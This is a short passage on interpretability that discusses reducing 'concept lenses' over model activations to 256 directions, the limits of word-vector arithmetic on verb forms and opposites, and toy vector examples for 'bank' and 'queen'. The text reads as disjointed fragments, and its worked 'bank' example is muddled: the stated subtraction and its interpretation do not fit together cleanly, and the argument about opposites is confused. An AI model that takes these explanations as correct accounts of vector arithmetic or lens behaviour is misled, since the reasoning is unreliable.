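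The activations have 4,096 dimensions, but reducing the lenses to their 256 strongest directions left the accuracy unchanged. This suggests that the information relevant to these tasks occupies a small part of the space, and that much of the rest interferes when a researcher subtracts whole activations.

The arithmetic still failed on some tasks. When it gave the wrong answer for verb forms, the nearest word was often one of those in the original expression. It also cannot represent opposites, because "possible" minus "impossible" would have to equal "impossible" minus "possible", which is true only if the two words have the same vector.

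In the earlier example with axes for finance, river and word form, the average vector for "bank" was (0.8, 0.2, 1). An ideal concept lens would set the word-form component to zero, giving (0.8, 0.2, 0). Subtracting that from the vector for a river bank, (0, 1, 1), leaves (−0.8, 0.8, 1). The word-form component is unchanged, but the finance component is still negative because the lens does not separate the two meanings of "bank".

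The same limit applies to "queen". Its meaning includes both royalty and being a person, so the concept heads would copy both. With a concept lens, subtracting a royalty vector could leave the spelling of "queen" intact, but it could still remove the information that the queen is a person.
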